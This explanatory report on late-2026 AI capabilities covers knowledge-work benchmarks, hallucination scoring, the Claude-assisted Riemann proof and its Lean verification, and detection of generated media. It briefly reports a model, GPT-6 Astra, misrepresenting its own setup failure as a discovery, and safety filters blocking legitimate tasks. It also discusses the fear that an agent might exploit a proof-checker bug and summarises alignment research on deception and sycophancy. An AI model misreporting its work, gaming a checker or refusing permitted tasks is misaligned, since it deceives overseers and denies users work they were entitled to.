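AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests models on 91 knowledge-work tasks from four large projects, which involve thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports the results from the benchmark's launch in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model, but it met all of them on only about three tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model met even half the requirements.

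Weaker models overlooked relevant files or delivered something unusable. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. Suppose a contract gives a delivery date, a later email moves it, and a meeting transcript shows that the customer never agreed to the change. A report that relies on the email would give the wrong deadline, even if it cited the email accurately, and a reader would have to repeat much of the research to notice the error.

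The main AA-Briefcase score is now an Elo rating that combines rubric success with the quality of analysis and presentation. In September, Fable 5.1 had 1,662 and GPT-6 Astra had 1,562, so Fable is expected to win 64% of comparisons between the two. Because the rating is relative, a model can gain 100 points without fully completing any more tasks.

Other tests give the model the documents it needs, so they measure reading separately from searching. In GDP.pdf, a model answers questions from a long PDF without tools, and Artificial Analysis gives credit only when an answer meets every rubric item. HANDBOOK.md tests whether agents follow long company policies while they work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 first on that test with 52.3%, followed by the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 47.7% and Fable 5.1 with 47.1%. Because the model has the policies throughout, scores of about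 50% suggest that applying many rules at once is difficult even when none is hard to find.

Models are useful for gathering material on a scale that few people would attempt. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a business. The model came up with a news service for equipment sales representatives and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. The example shows how much a model can read, but nobody graded the issues for missed projects.

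### Legal and financial analysis

Harvey LAB tests how well models do legal work. Each assignment comes with a detailed brief, and the model has to find the relevant facts in several documents and apply them in a finished piece of work. In Artificial Analysis's version, Harvey LAB-AA, a model gets credit for an assignment only if its work satisfies the whole list of requirements. It gets nothing if it makes up a citation or is wrong about any other important fact.

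Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* reports OpenAI's November results. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 15% of the assignments at $6.35 each, GPT-6.2 Sol passed 11.1% at $1.92, and Fable 5.2 passed 7.2% at $39.84. OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting, so the cost difference is larger than most users would see. The low pass rates are more striking than the ranking. By this test's standard, about six in seven of Astra's submissions were incomplete or wrong, so a firm would need to check its work before filing it.

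*GDPx*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is harder still. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) set out to cover the fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, including chip design, biology, law, finance and software, and fourteen specialist companies helped write the 206 tasks. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the facts it needs in some 2,000 files. The usual time limit is eight hours.

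At the launch in early November, the best model, Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Nearly every model scored zero in both law and finance. All eleven fields count equally, so a model with two zeros must average 14.7% in the other nine to reach 12% overall. Safety filters also lowered some scores by blocking tasks in computer security, biology and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend).

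By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). The best model from any other company, Gemini 4 Carbon, had reached 10.9%.

### Why the same model gets 15% and 78%

GPT-6.2 Astra's November scores cover almost the whole range from failure to success.

| Test | How a model earns credit | Score |
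|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Partial credit on professional assignments | 78.3% |
| AutomationBench | Every check on an office workflow must pass | 52.4% |
| GDPx | Specialist tasks, with no partial credit in law and finance | 19.3% |
| Harvey LAB-AA | Every requirement met and no material factual error | 15.0% |

Part of the difference comes from the pass mark. If a rubric has 20 requirements and a model meets 18 of them on every task, it scores 90% with partial credit and zero without it. On AA-Briefcase, for example, Fable 5's documents ranked first among the models but fully satisfied the graders on only 3% of tasks. Kan and colleagues also publish a version of their ranking with partial credit, because models that all score zero can't be ranked against each other.

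Either rule can be right, depending on how the work will be used. A draft that meets 18 of the 20 requirements is useful to a consultant who wants a starting point, but a lawyer who needs something to file has to find the two that the model missed, and may not know how many it missed.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. OpenAI asked professionals for typical work from their occupations. SemiAnalysis wanted tasks that leading models would solve less than a fifth of the time, so its 12% is low partly by design, as were the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Neither percentage is an estimate of how much of a profession's work AI can do.

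Scores on legal work can vary widely from one test to another. In June, Fable 5 passed 40.9% of the corporate law tasks in APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the data company Mercor, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*. Its successor, Fable 5.2, is stronger but passes 7.2% on Harvey LAB-AA, so the drop must come from the tests. Nearly all models scored zero on GDPx's legal tasks.

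GDPval also compares models with people, whose work has flaws too. In a METR review, software maintainers approved only 68% of code that their own projects had once accepted. Many professionals' first drafts would probably fail a strict rubric as well. A pass rate of 15% would be respectable if practising lawyers got 30% on the same assignments, and poor if they got 95%.

### Epoch AI's own work

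Epoch AI tested models on the work its staff do, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The models had to gather context and use tools, as the staff do. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. For every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in Hong's November comparison.

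Models may be meeting the easier requirements, so the 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the job is automated. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

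That error is worse than a missing paragraph. The 22% figure was correct, so checking it against the data would not have exposed the problem, and someone had to ask why the runs had failed.

Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful for tracking progress, but the average score on the remaining tasks understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do. The study covers one small research organisation, whose staff wrote the tasks and set the standard. It is still some of the best evidence on current models, because the graders knew how they would use the finished work.

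### False statements and the option to abstain

AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions, and The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* says they cover 40 topics. The overall score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing when a model declines to answer. On an ordinary exam, by contrast, a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one, so guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining.

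If a model has a probability p of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p) points on average. This is positive only when p is above 0.5, so a model does best by answering only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. To do this, it has to judge fairly well how likely its answer is to be right.

The Intelligence Index uses two measures from this test. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answered correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

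| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Overall score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 | 50% | 80% | +10 |
| Model B | 1,350 | 300 | 1,350 | 45% | 18% | +35 |

Model A answers slightly more questions correctly than Model B, but it also gives four times as many false answers, so Model B is the better choice for someone who can't check the answers.

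A model can have a high hallucination rate and still rarely give false answers. One that gets 95% of questions right, 4% wrong and abstains on 1% has a hallucination rate of 80%, the same as Model A, but gives a false answer to only about one question in 25. The test runs without tools, so it measures what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it can't recall the answer. An assistant that can search the web may make fewer of these errors but introduce others, such as misreading a source.

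Small error rates add up over a long report, as they do over an agent's many steps. A legal brief with 60 citations, each with an independent 1% chance of being invented, has a 45% chance of containing at least one invented citation. That brief would score zero on Harvey LAB-AA, and a judge might treat it just as harshly.

After testing Fable 5.2, Mollick writes that the gaps in its ability are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. The failures on AA-Briefcase and in Epoch's pilot experiment fit that description fairly well. They involved missed connections or bad inferences more than invented facts, which makes them harder to catch by fact-checking.

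### Prose quality

Opinions of the writing itself are less favourable. thezvi's *AI #196*, a November round-up, says AI systems remain "remarkably bad" at writing. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra's prose as "more direct and specific, with fewer generic takeaways and less filler", a description that reflects what readers had disliked in earlier models.

User votes can't establish which model is best. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers, the top ten models were within about 30 Elo points of each other in July, according to TechCentral. A model with a 30-point lead wins 54% of its comparisons with the lower-rated model, so voters had only a slight preference among the ten. Voters also judged whole answers, and may have preferred a pleasing answer to a correct one.

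Some presentation faults are easy to fix. In the GDPval study, black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. The researchers then told the model to convert its documents to images and look at them, which eliminated the squares, cut the share of slide decks with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%, and raised the model's win rate by five percentage points.

Deciding what to leave out is harder to teach with a checklist. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, the model included so much information that the point was hard to see, while Epoch's designer drew a simple chart.

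## Mathematical and scientific results

Open problems that frontier systems have solved are the clearest evidence of what these systems can do at their best, though they don't show how often the systems succeed. A proof is either valid or not, and other people can check it, whereas experts can disagree about whether a memo is good. The model also can't have memorised the answer from its training data if the problem was still open.

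### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

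The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are below any number x. The Riemann hypothesis implies that, for x above 2,657, this estimate is off by less than √x · ln x / (8π). For the 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, that is an error of at most 1.1 million, or about 0.003%. A single zero with a real part of 3/4 would make the largest errors grow roughly like x^0.75 instead of √x. When x is a trillion, x^0.75 is a thousand times as large as √x.

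Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these relatives of the zeta function to study primes grouped by remainder, for example those that leave 1 and those that leave 3 when divided by 4. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that large parts of number theory depended on assuming the generalised hypothesis. Results that needed it only for Dirichlet L-functions are now theorems.

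Few people expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million award. Forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that AI or humans would solve another of the seven by the end of the year.

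### Alpöge's part and Claude's part

The proof builds on work by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a similar statement in a simpler setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits the number of points of a certain kind by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at most ten points. The method relies on calculus, because a repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the method did not carry over to them.

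Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts in which each link takes the place of one more repetition. He had seen two ideas work together in a simplified problem and steered the project toward a similar situation in the real one. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be, suggesting √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge writes that by the end Claude had "far outpaced" him. He is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and he warned that his description of them "might make zero sense".

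The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, and used an internal version of Claude, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). On the first day, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the zeros' real parts all stay below some fixed number less than 1. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime, and called the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

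The evidence for how Alpöge and Claude divided the work is Alpöge's own account, which is much weaker than the evidence for the theorem. If the account is right, Claude contributed essential ideas as well as calculation. Even so, Claude might not have picked this approach without a specialist who knew Stepanov's method and what was missing from it.

People may also have been closer to a proof than the forecasts suggest. Hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Williams reports that mathematicians are still working through Masullo's draft. Computers finished checking Alpöge's much longer proof within days.

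### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, instead of a conventional paper. A small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel uses fixed logical rules and has nothing in common with a language model. Readers can therefore accept the result without trusting Claude.

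A claim that Lean has checked a theorem can still mislead. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains how to test such a claim, starting with whether the code states the right theorem. The post gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more. This version is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A different mistake in the statement could make a famous problem trivially easy.

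The Riemann hypothesis takes only a couple of lines to state in Lean, and experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers copied the statement into a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Other theorems are much harder to state. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

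The code must also compile, which can be difficult at this scale. Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, and the same author ran out of memory trying to compile it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof.

A proof can also assume part of what it should prove by adding it as an axiom. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An extension of the proof to further functions, which Axiom announced on 29 November, relies on three extra axioms. These stand for published theorems, and someone still has to confirm that they match those theorems, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

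The last worry is that the kernel has a bug. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people feared that an agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. He still wrote con-leche, a checker formally proven never to accept a false proof. According to Sutherland (2026) in *RH Lean proof*, con-leche accepted the Riemann proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. Several other checkers, written by different people in different languages, also accepted it. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

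On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran this version through six kernels, and all accepted it. Alpöge has acknowledged that much of the first version was unnecessary, so its length doesn't show how hard the theorem is. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he also said he had been joking about a written version of more than 250,000 pages, a figure that many news reports repeated.

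Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and a kernel's check doesn't explain that. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, said in the first days that no human yet understood the proof. Some of the argument has since become clearer. Root.cz reports that one central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by very large numbers but must also be small. These requirements conflict because a nonzero whole number divisible by a million can't be smaller than a million.

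Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from three companies' AI systems. It reduces the main step to thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not yet prove in ordinary mathematical language. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note on the core of the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Tao, who had argued that summer that mathematicians should give less credit for proving a result first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing it.

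### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Riemann proof is a single success, and Alpöge did not say how many problems Claude had failed to solve. OpenAI's 6 October release shows more about how often a model succeeds, because the number of problems it tried is known. The first figure below comes from thezvi and the third from Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research.

| What is counted | Number |
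|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | About 4,000 |
| Manuscripts released | 722 |
| Problems solved or advanced | 372 |
| Manuscripts with some Lean code | About 45% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn over a sign error | 3 |

The model solved or advanced about 9% of the problems (372 out of 4,000). There are 722 manuscripts, nearly two for each problem with a result, so dividing the number of manuscripts by 4,000 would overstate the rate as 18%. The rate of complete solutions is lower than 9% unless all 372 results are full solutions.

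A list of solved problems shows what a model can do, but not how often it succeeds. If another company tried 40,000 problems and solved 372, its list would be just as long as OpenAI's, but its model would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. A mathematician who wants to know whether OpenAI's model will solve her problem needs the success rate, and even that is a good guide only if her problem resembles the ones OpenAI chose.

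OpenAI mostly gave its model a single prompt for each problem, so 9% probably understates what the model could achieve with repeated attempts or expert guidance. Even 9% is remarkable, because no mathematician could expect to make progress on that share of open problems across so many fields.

Xena reports that of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. McBurnett ran all the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent, but this doesn't show that they prove what the papers claim.

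OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts one day after the release, so there may be more faulty papers. All three were among the roughly 400 without any Lean code. Lean's proof checker catches mistakes such as a wrong sign, which a tired reader can miss.

### Other open problems

AI systems solved several more famous problems in the same six months. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements in which it grows faster than he predicted. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians checked the proof. Williams calls it the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem.

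Alpöge worked out a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Anthropic's AI and posted it in July, according to HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof With Anthropic AI*. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, which move each point of a space to another point. It held that if such a map changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Checking it only requires calculating the factor and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

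In September, OpenAI's agents settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They showed that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents took 88 hours, according to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026). The work reportedly cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems in parallel, according to ENTER.CO. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a related result the same day and a stronger one in November.

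OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November, and the proof checker Lean accepted it, as the mathematician Gil Kalai reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). The conjecture concerned polyhedra, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. It held that any two corners are connected by a path of edges whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of sides. It matters in optimisation because the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under many constraints, moves from corner to corner along these edges.

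### Science that needs experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously capable systems. Williams considers both this view and the alternative that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. Results in the experimental sciences help decide between these views.

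Software can check a formal proof, but testing a biological claim usually takes experiments. To find out whether a protein causes a disease, a biologist has to grow cells, block the protein and compare the results with untreated cells, which can take months. The experiment can also fail because of a contaminated sample, so a negative result doesn't always show that the idea was wrong. Even if an AI system proposes a thousand explanations in an afternoon, someone still has to test them.

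Some benchmarks avoid the wait by using finished research, as ReplicationBench does with astrophysics papers. Models scored low on ReplicationBench and on PaperArena, where experts did far better, but these scores probably understate what current models can do. Neither benchmark tests whether a system can find something new. An agent reproducing a published result is told that the result exists and roughly how the original researchers got it.

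More recent evidence shows weak judgement in experimental work. The model that solved the black-hole problems, which are largely mathematical, did much worse in biology exercises. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra mistook the effects of its own faulty setting for a discovery.

The alternative Williams describes therefore fits the evidence better so far, at least in its weaker form. Systems can do useful scientific work, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a poor guide to how well they design and interpret experiments.

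### Choosing what to research

Research on AI itself offers a closer comparison, because computers can run many of the experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

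Each failure in that study came with a measurement, so an agent could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again, much as a programming agent runs tests. The result is strong evidence that agents can improve on experts' ideas when the goal is clear and feedback is fast. It is weaker evidence that they can do so for behaviour that nobody has yet learned to measure, or that the same methods would work on frontier models.

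*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on an earlier stage of research, judging which of two proposals is better. Across 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing.

With only 92 pairs, chance can easily move a score by five percentage points. A 95% interval around the best model's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model was clearly worse than the human estimate and perhaps only slightly better than chance. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. A score slightly below 50% could be bad luck, but there was no sign that the improvements in mathematics and programming had carried over to this test.

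Ease of checking, which helped models advance early in software, explains much of this pattern. Finding out which of two research proposals would have led to more important results would require carrying out both, which might take years. Even the experts in *TASTE* were predicting, so a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong.

But models also do poorly on some tasks whose results are easy to check. Lean can check a proof of any of OpenAI's 4,000 problems once someone has stated the problem correctly, yet the model made no reported progress on more than 90% of them. Models also loaded almost no dishes into a simulated dishwasher, though a computer can easily count them. Easy checking makes it possible to train a model on a task and to recognise success, but the model still has to find a solution.

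Models can also have good judgement about questions that nobody can check immediately. Claude suggested the length of the chain in the Riemann proof, and nobody could confirm that the suggestion was right until the proof was finished. The progress that METR found on hard-to-score tasks suggests the same.

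## Generated images, video and speech judged by people

There is no single correct picture of a harbour at dawn, so researchers mostly ask people to judge generated media. In a preference contest, people choose the better of two outputs. In a detection experiment, they try to tell generated material from real photographs or recordings. Neither method directly checks whether an output is correct, for example whether a picture shows the five cups the user asked for.

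### How systems make images, video and speech

Many image and video generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in small steps. To train one, developers mix each training picture with noise:

noisy pixel = √a × original pixel + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a low value leaves almost only noise. The network estimates the noise from the noisy picture and its caption, and training reduces the error in that estimate.

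To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the network runs again on the slightly cleaner picture. Removing all the noise at once would work badly because small errors in the first estimate would badly distort the picture. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an error of 0.1 in the noise estimate shifts the recovered pixel by almost 1 when the picture is almost all noise (a = 0.01), but by only 0.17 when a is 0.25. Early steps therefore settle the rough layout, and later ones add detail. A video model can remove noise from many frames together, which helps keep a face the same across frames.

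Other generators predict pieces in sequence, as a language model does with words. One program converts pictures or sounds into tokens, each standing for a small patch of the picture or a fraction of a second of sound. The model outputs new tokens one at a time, and another program converts them back into pictures or sounds. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested 138 systems on listeners, including speech generators of both types. A voice-cloning system also needs a sample of the voice it will imitate. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used about four minutes of speech per person.

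A general-purpose model can produce an image's tokens itself or call a separate image generator. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes ChatGPT passing a user's description to DALL·E, a diffusion model. A model can also write code that draws, and Artificial Analysis includes a test of this, Code2Video-AA, among its coding tests. Code suits a bar chart because the program calculates each bar's height from the data, while an image generator only makes something that looks like a chart.

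### Preference contests

Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a typical contest, a blind comparison of two models' images for the same prompt. Each model makes only one image, so nobody can select its best attempt. The company then finds the Elo ratings that best fit all the votes. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, the probability that a voter prefers A is

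P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons, and one rated 400 points above wins about 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting one open-weight model, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1,000. These ratings come from its *Text to Image Leaderboard* in September 2026, and the last column applies the formula to them.

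| Model | Released | Rating | Comparisons the leader should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | September 2026 | 1,195 | – |
| Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | 1,100 | 63% |
| DALL·E 3 | September 2023 | 776 | 92% |
| DALL·E 2 | September 2022 | 542 | 98% |

Voters clearly prefer newer models to those of 2022 and 2023. The order of the top models is much less certain. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led the next model by six points, but each rating has a margin of error of about nine points.

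Ratios of ratings are meaningless because the zero point is arbitrary. On Arena (2026), which runs a similar contest, the best open image model scores about 200 points below the leader, so it should win only about a quarter of their comparisons, even though its score is 86% of the leader's.

Ratings also depend on who votes and which prompts are used. In June, Artificial Analysis rated HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 and GPT Image 1.5 equally, at 1,265. In September, after changes to the contest, it rated HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 at 1,020 and GPT Image 1.5 at 1,105. Voters now favoured GPT Image 1.5 in about 62% of comparisons between the two, though neither model had necessarily become worse.

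### Telling generated media from real

If half the items in a detection experiment are real, someone who can't tell the difference will be right about 50% of the time. The share of generated items that people catch has no fixed chance level, because it depends on how readily they call things fake. For example, a viewer who calls everything fake catches every generated item but also mislabels every real one.

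Both rates are available for the studies by Kramer, by Lavan, and by Müller and Choong, and for two others. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) used greyscale pictures cropped to the inner face. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed students silent five-second clips of people speaking, some taken from real footage and others made by seven video generators.

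| Material | Study | People | Generated items identified | Real items identified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces made with ChatGPT | Kramer and colleagues | 110 | 20% | 62% | 41% |
| Cropped grey faces | Sulimani and colleagues | 54 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Voice clones | Lavan and colleagues | 50 | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| Speech from 138 systems | Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71% | 64% | 68% |
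| People speaking on video | Shykula and colleagues | About 118 | 53% | 76% | 64% |

**Faces.** Kramer's participants judged 38% of real photographs to be fake but only 20% of generated faces, so the generated faces looked more real. These percentages are estimates from a statistical model; participants' raw accuracy was 43%. Researchers call this effect hyperrealism. It is stronger in older adults, according to the University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026).

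In most other studies of faces, people also perform near chance. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found this among 2,203 students, even with faces from an older generator. Homeland Security Newswire's *People Are Overconfident About Spotting AI Faces* describes an Australian study of 125 people, including 36 who were exceptionally good at recognising faces. Ordinary participants did slightly better than chance, and the exceptional group did only slightly better than the ordinary participants. GeekWeek's *Twarze AI budzą większe zaufanie niż prawdziwe osoby* reports a study in which 169 people were 58.4% accurate. They found faces from a newer generator less realistic but more trustworthy than faces from an older one.

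Sulimani's 65% is the exception. The faces in that study came from a different generator, and two-thirds of the participants said they looked at surface cues such as smooth skin. Training may also help. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that teaching people to look for the right cues nearly doubled their accuracy.

The Florida and Australian researchers removed faces with visible flaws before testing anyone. A fraudster would do the same, but the results apply only to selected pictures, not to everything a generator produces. For images in general, Das finds in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults caught about 71% of pictures from early versions of the generator Midjourney, compared with 54% from models released since 2025.

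**Voices.** In Lavan's study, listeners called voice clones human 58% of the time and real voices human 62% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Generic AI voices, which don't imitate a specific person, were easier to spot. Listeners called them human 41% of the time, compared with 81% for the real voices in the same experiment. Both experiments used the same real recordings, so mixing them with better fakes made listeners less likely to call them human.

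In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), participants judged a voice clone and a recording of the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised a generated voice as AI only about 60% of the time.

Müller and Choong's higher score partly reflects the older systems in their collection. Listeners caught 77% of fakes from one family of open models but 61% of those from commercial services. Accuracy on fakes had hardly changed since a similar study in 2021, but accuracy on real speech had fallen from 73% to 64%. People volunteered for both studies online, so the two groups may differ, but most likely listeners have become more suspicious of genuine recordings. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a study of 100 people, found a similar effect in video, where realistic AI clips undermined viewers' confidence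 in authentic ones.

**Video.** Students in a study by Shykula and colleagues could tell generated clips from real ones to some extent. They called 52.6% of generated clips fake, compared with 24% of real clips. The paper describes the 52.6% as near chance, but students who saw no difference would have called only about 24% of the generated clips fake. The exception was LTX 2.3 when it started from the first frame of a real video. Students called 25% of these clips fake, so the clips were practically indistinguishable from real footage.

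### The best-liked video is not the most realistic

Shykula and colleagues also list the generators' preference ratings from Artificial Analysis, so readers can compare the two kinds of judgement. The table covers clips made from text alone.

| Generator | Preference rating | Clips people identified as fake |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 1,221 | 77% |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,213 | 47% |
| Kling 3.0 | 1,212 | 58% |
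| Wan 2.6 | 1,185 | 75% |
| LTX 2.3 | 1,120 | 45% |
| Wan 2.2 | 1,106 | 52% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 1,016 | 43% |

Voters liked Grok's video best, but it was also the easiest to spot as AI-generated (77%). HunyuanVideo's was the least liked and at least as hard to spot as any other (43%). By the rating formula, voters should prefer Grok's video to HunyuanVideo's about three-quarters of the time. There were only about 100 to 130 judgements per generator, but the gap in detection is too large to be chance. The ratings cover all kinds of scenes, while the clips show only people speaking. Voters may also like dramatic lighting and polished faces that look less like an ordinary interview.

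### Whether the content is correct

Early generated faces often had distorted teeth, glasses that merged into the skin or badly attached ears. The Australian researchers say the most advanced faces no longer have such obvious flaws, and that an unusually symmetrical and average face is now a better clue that an image is generated.

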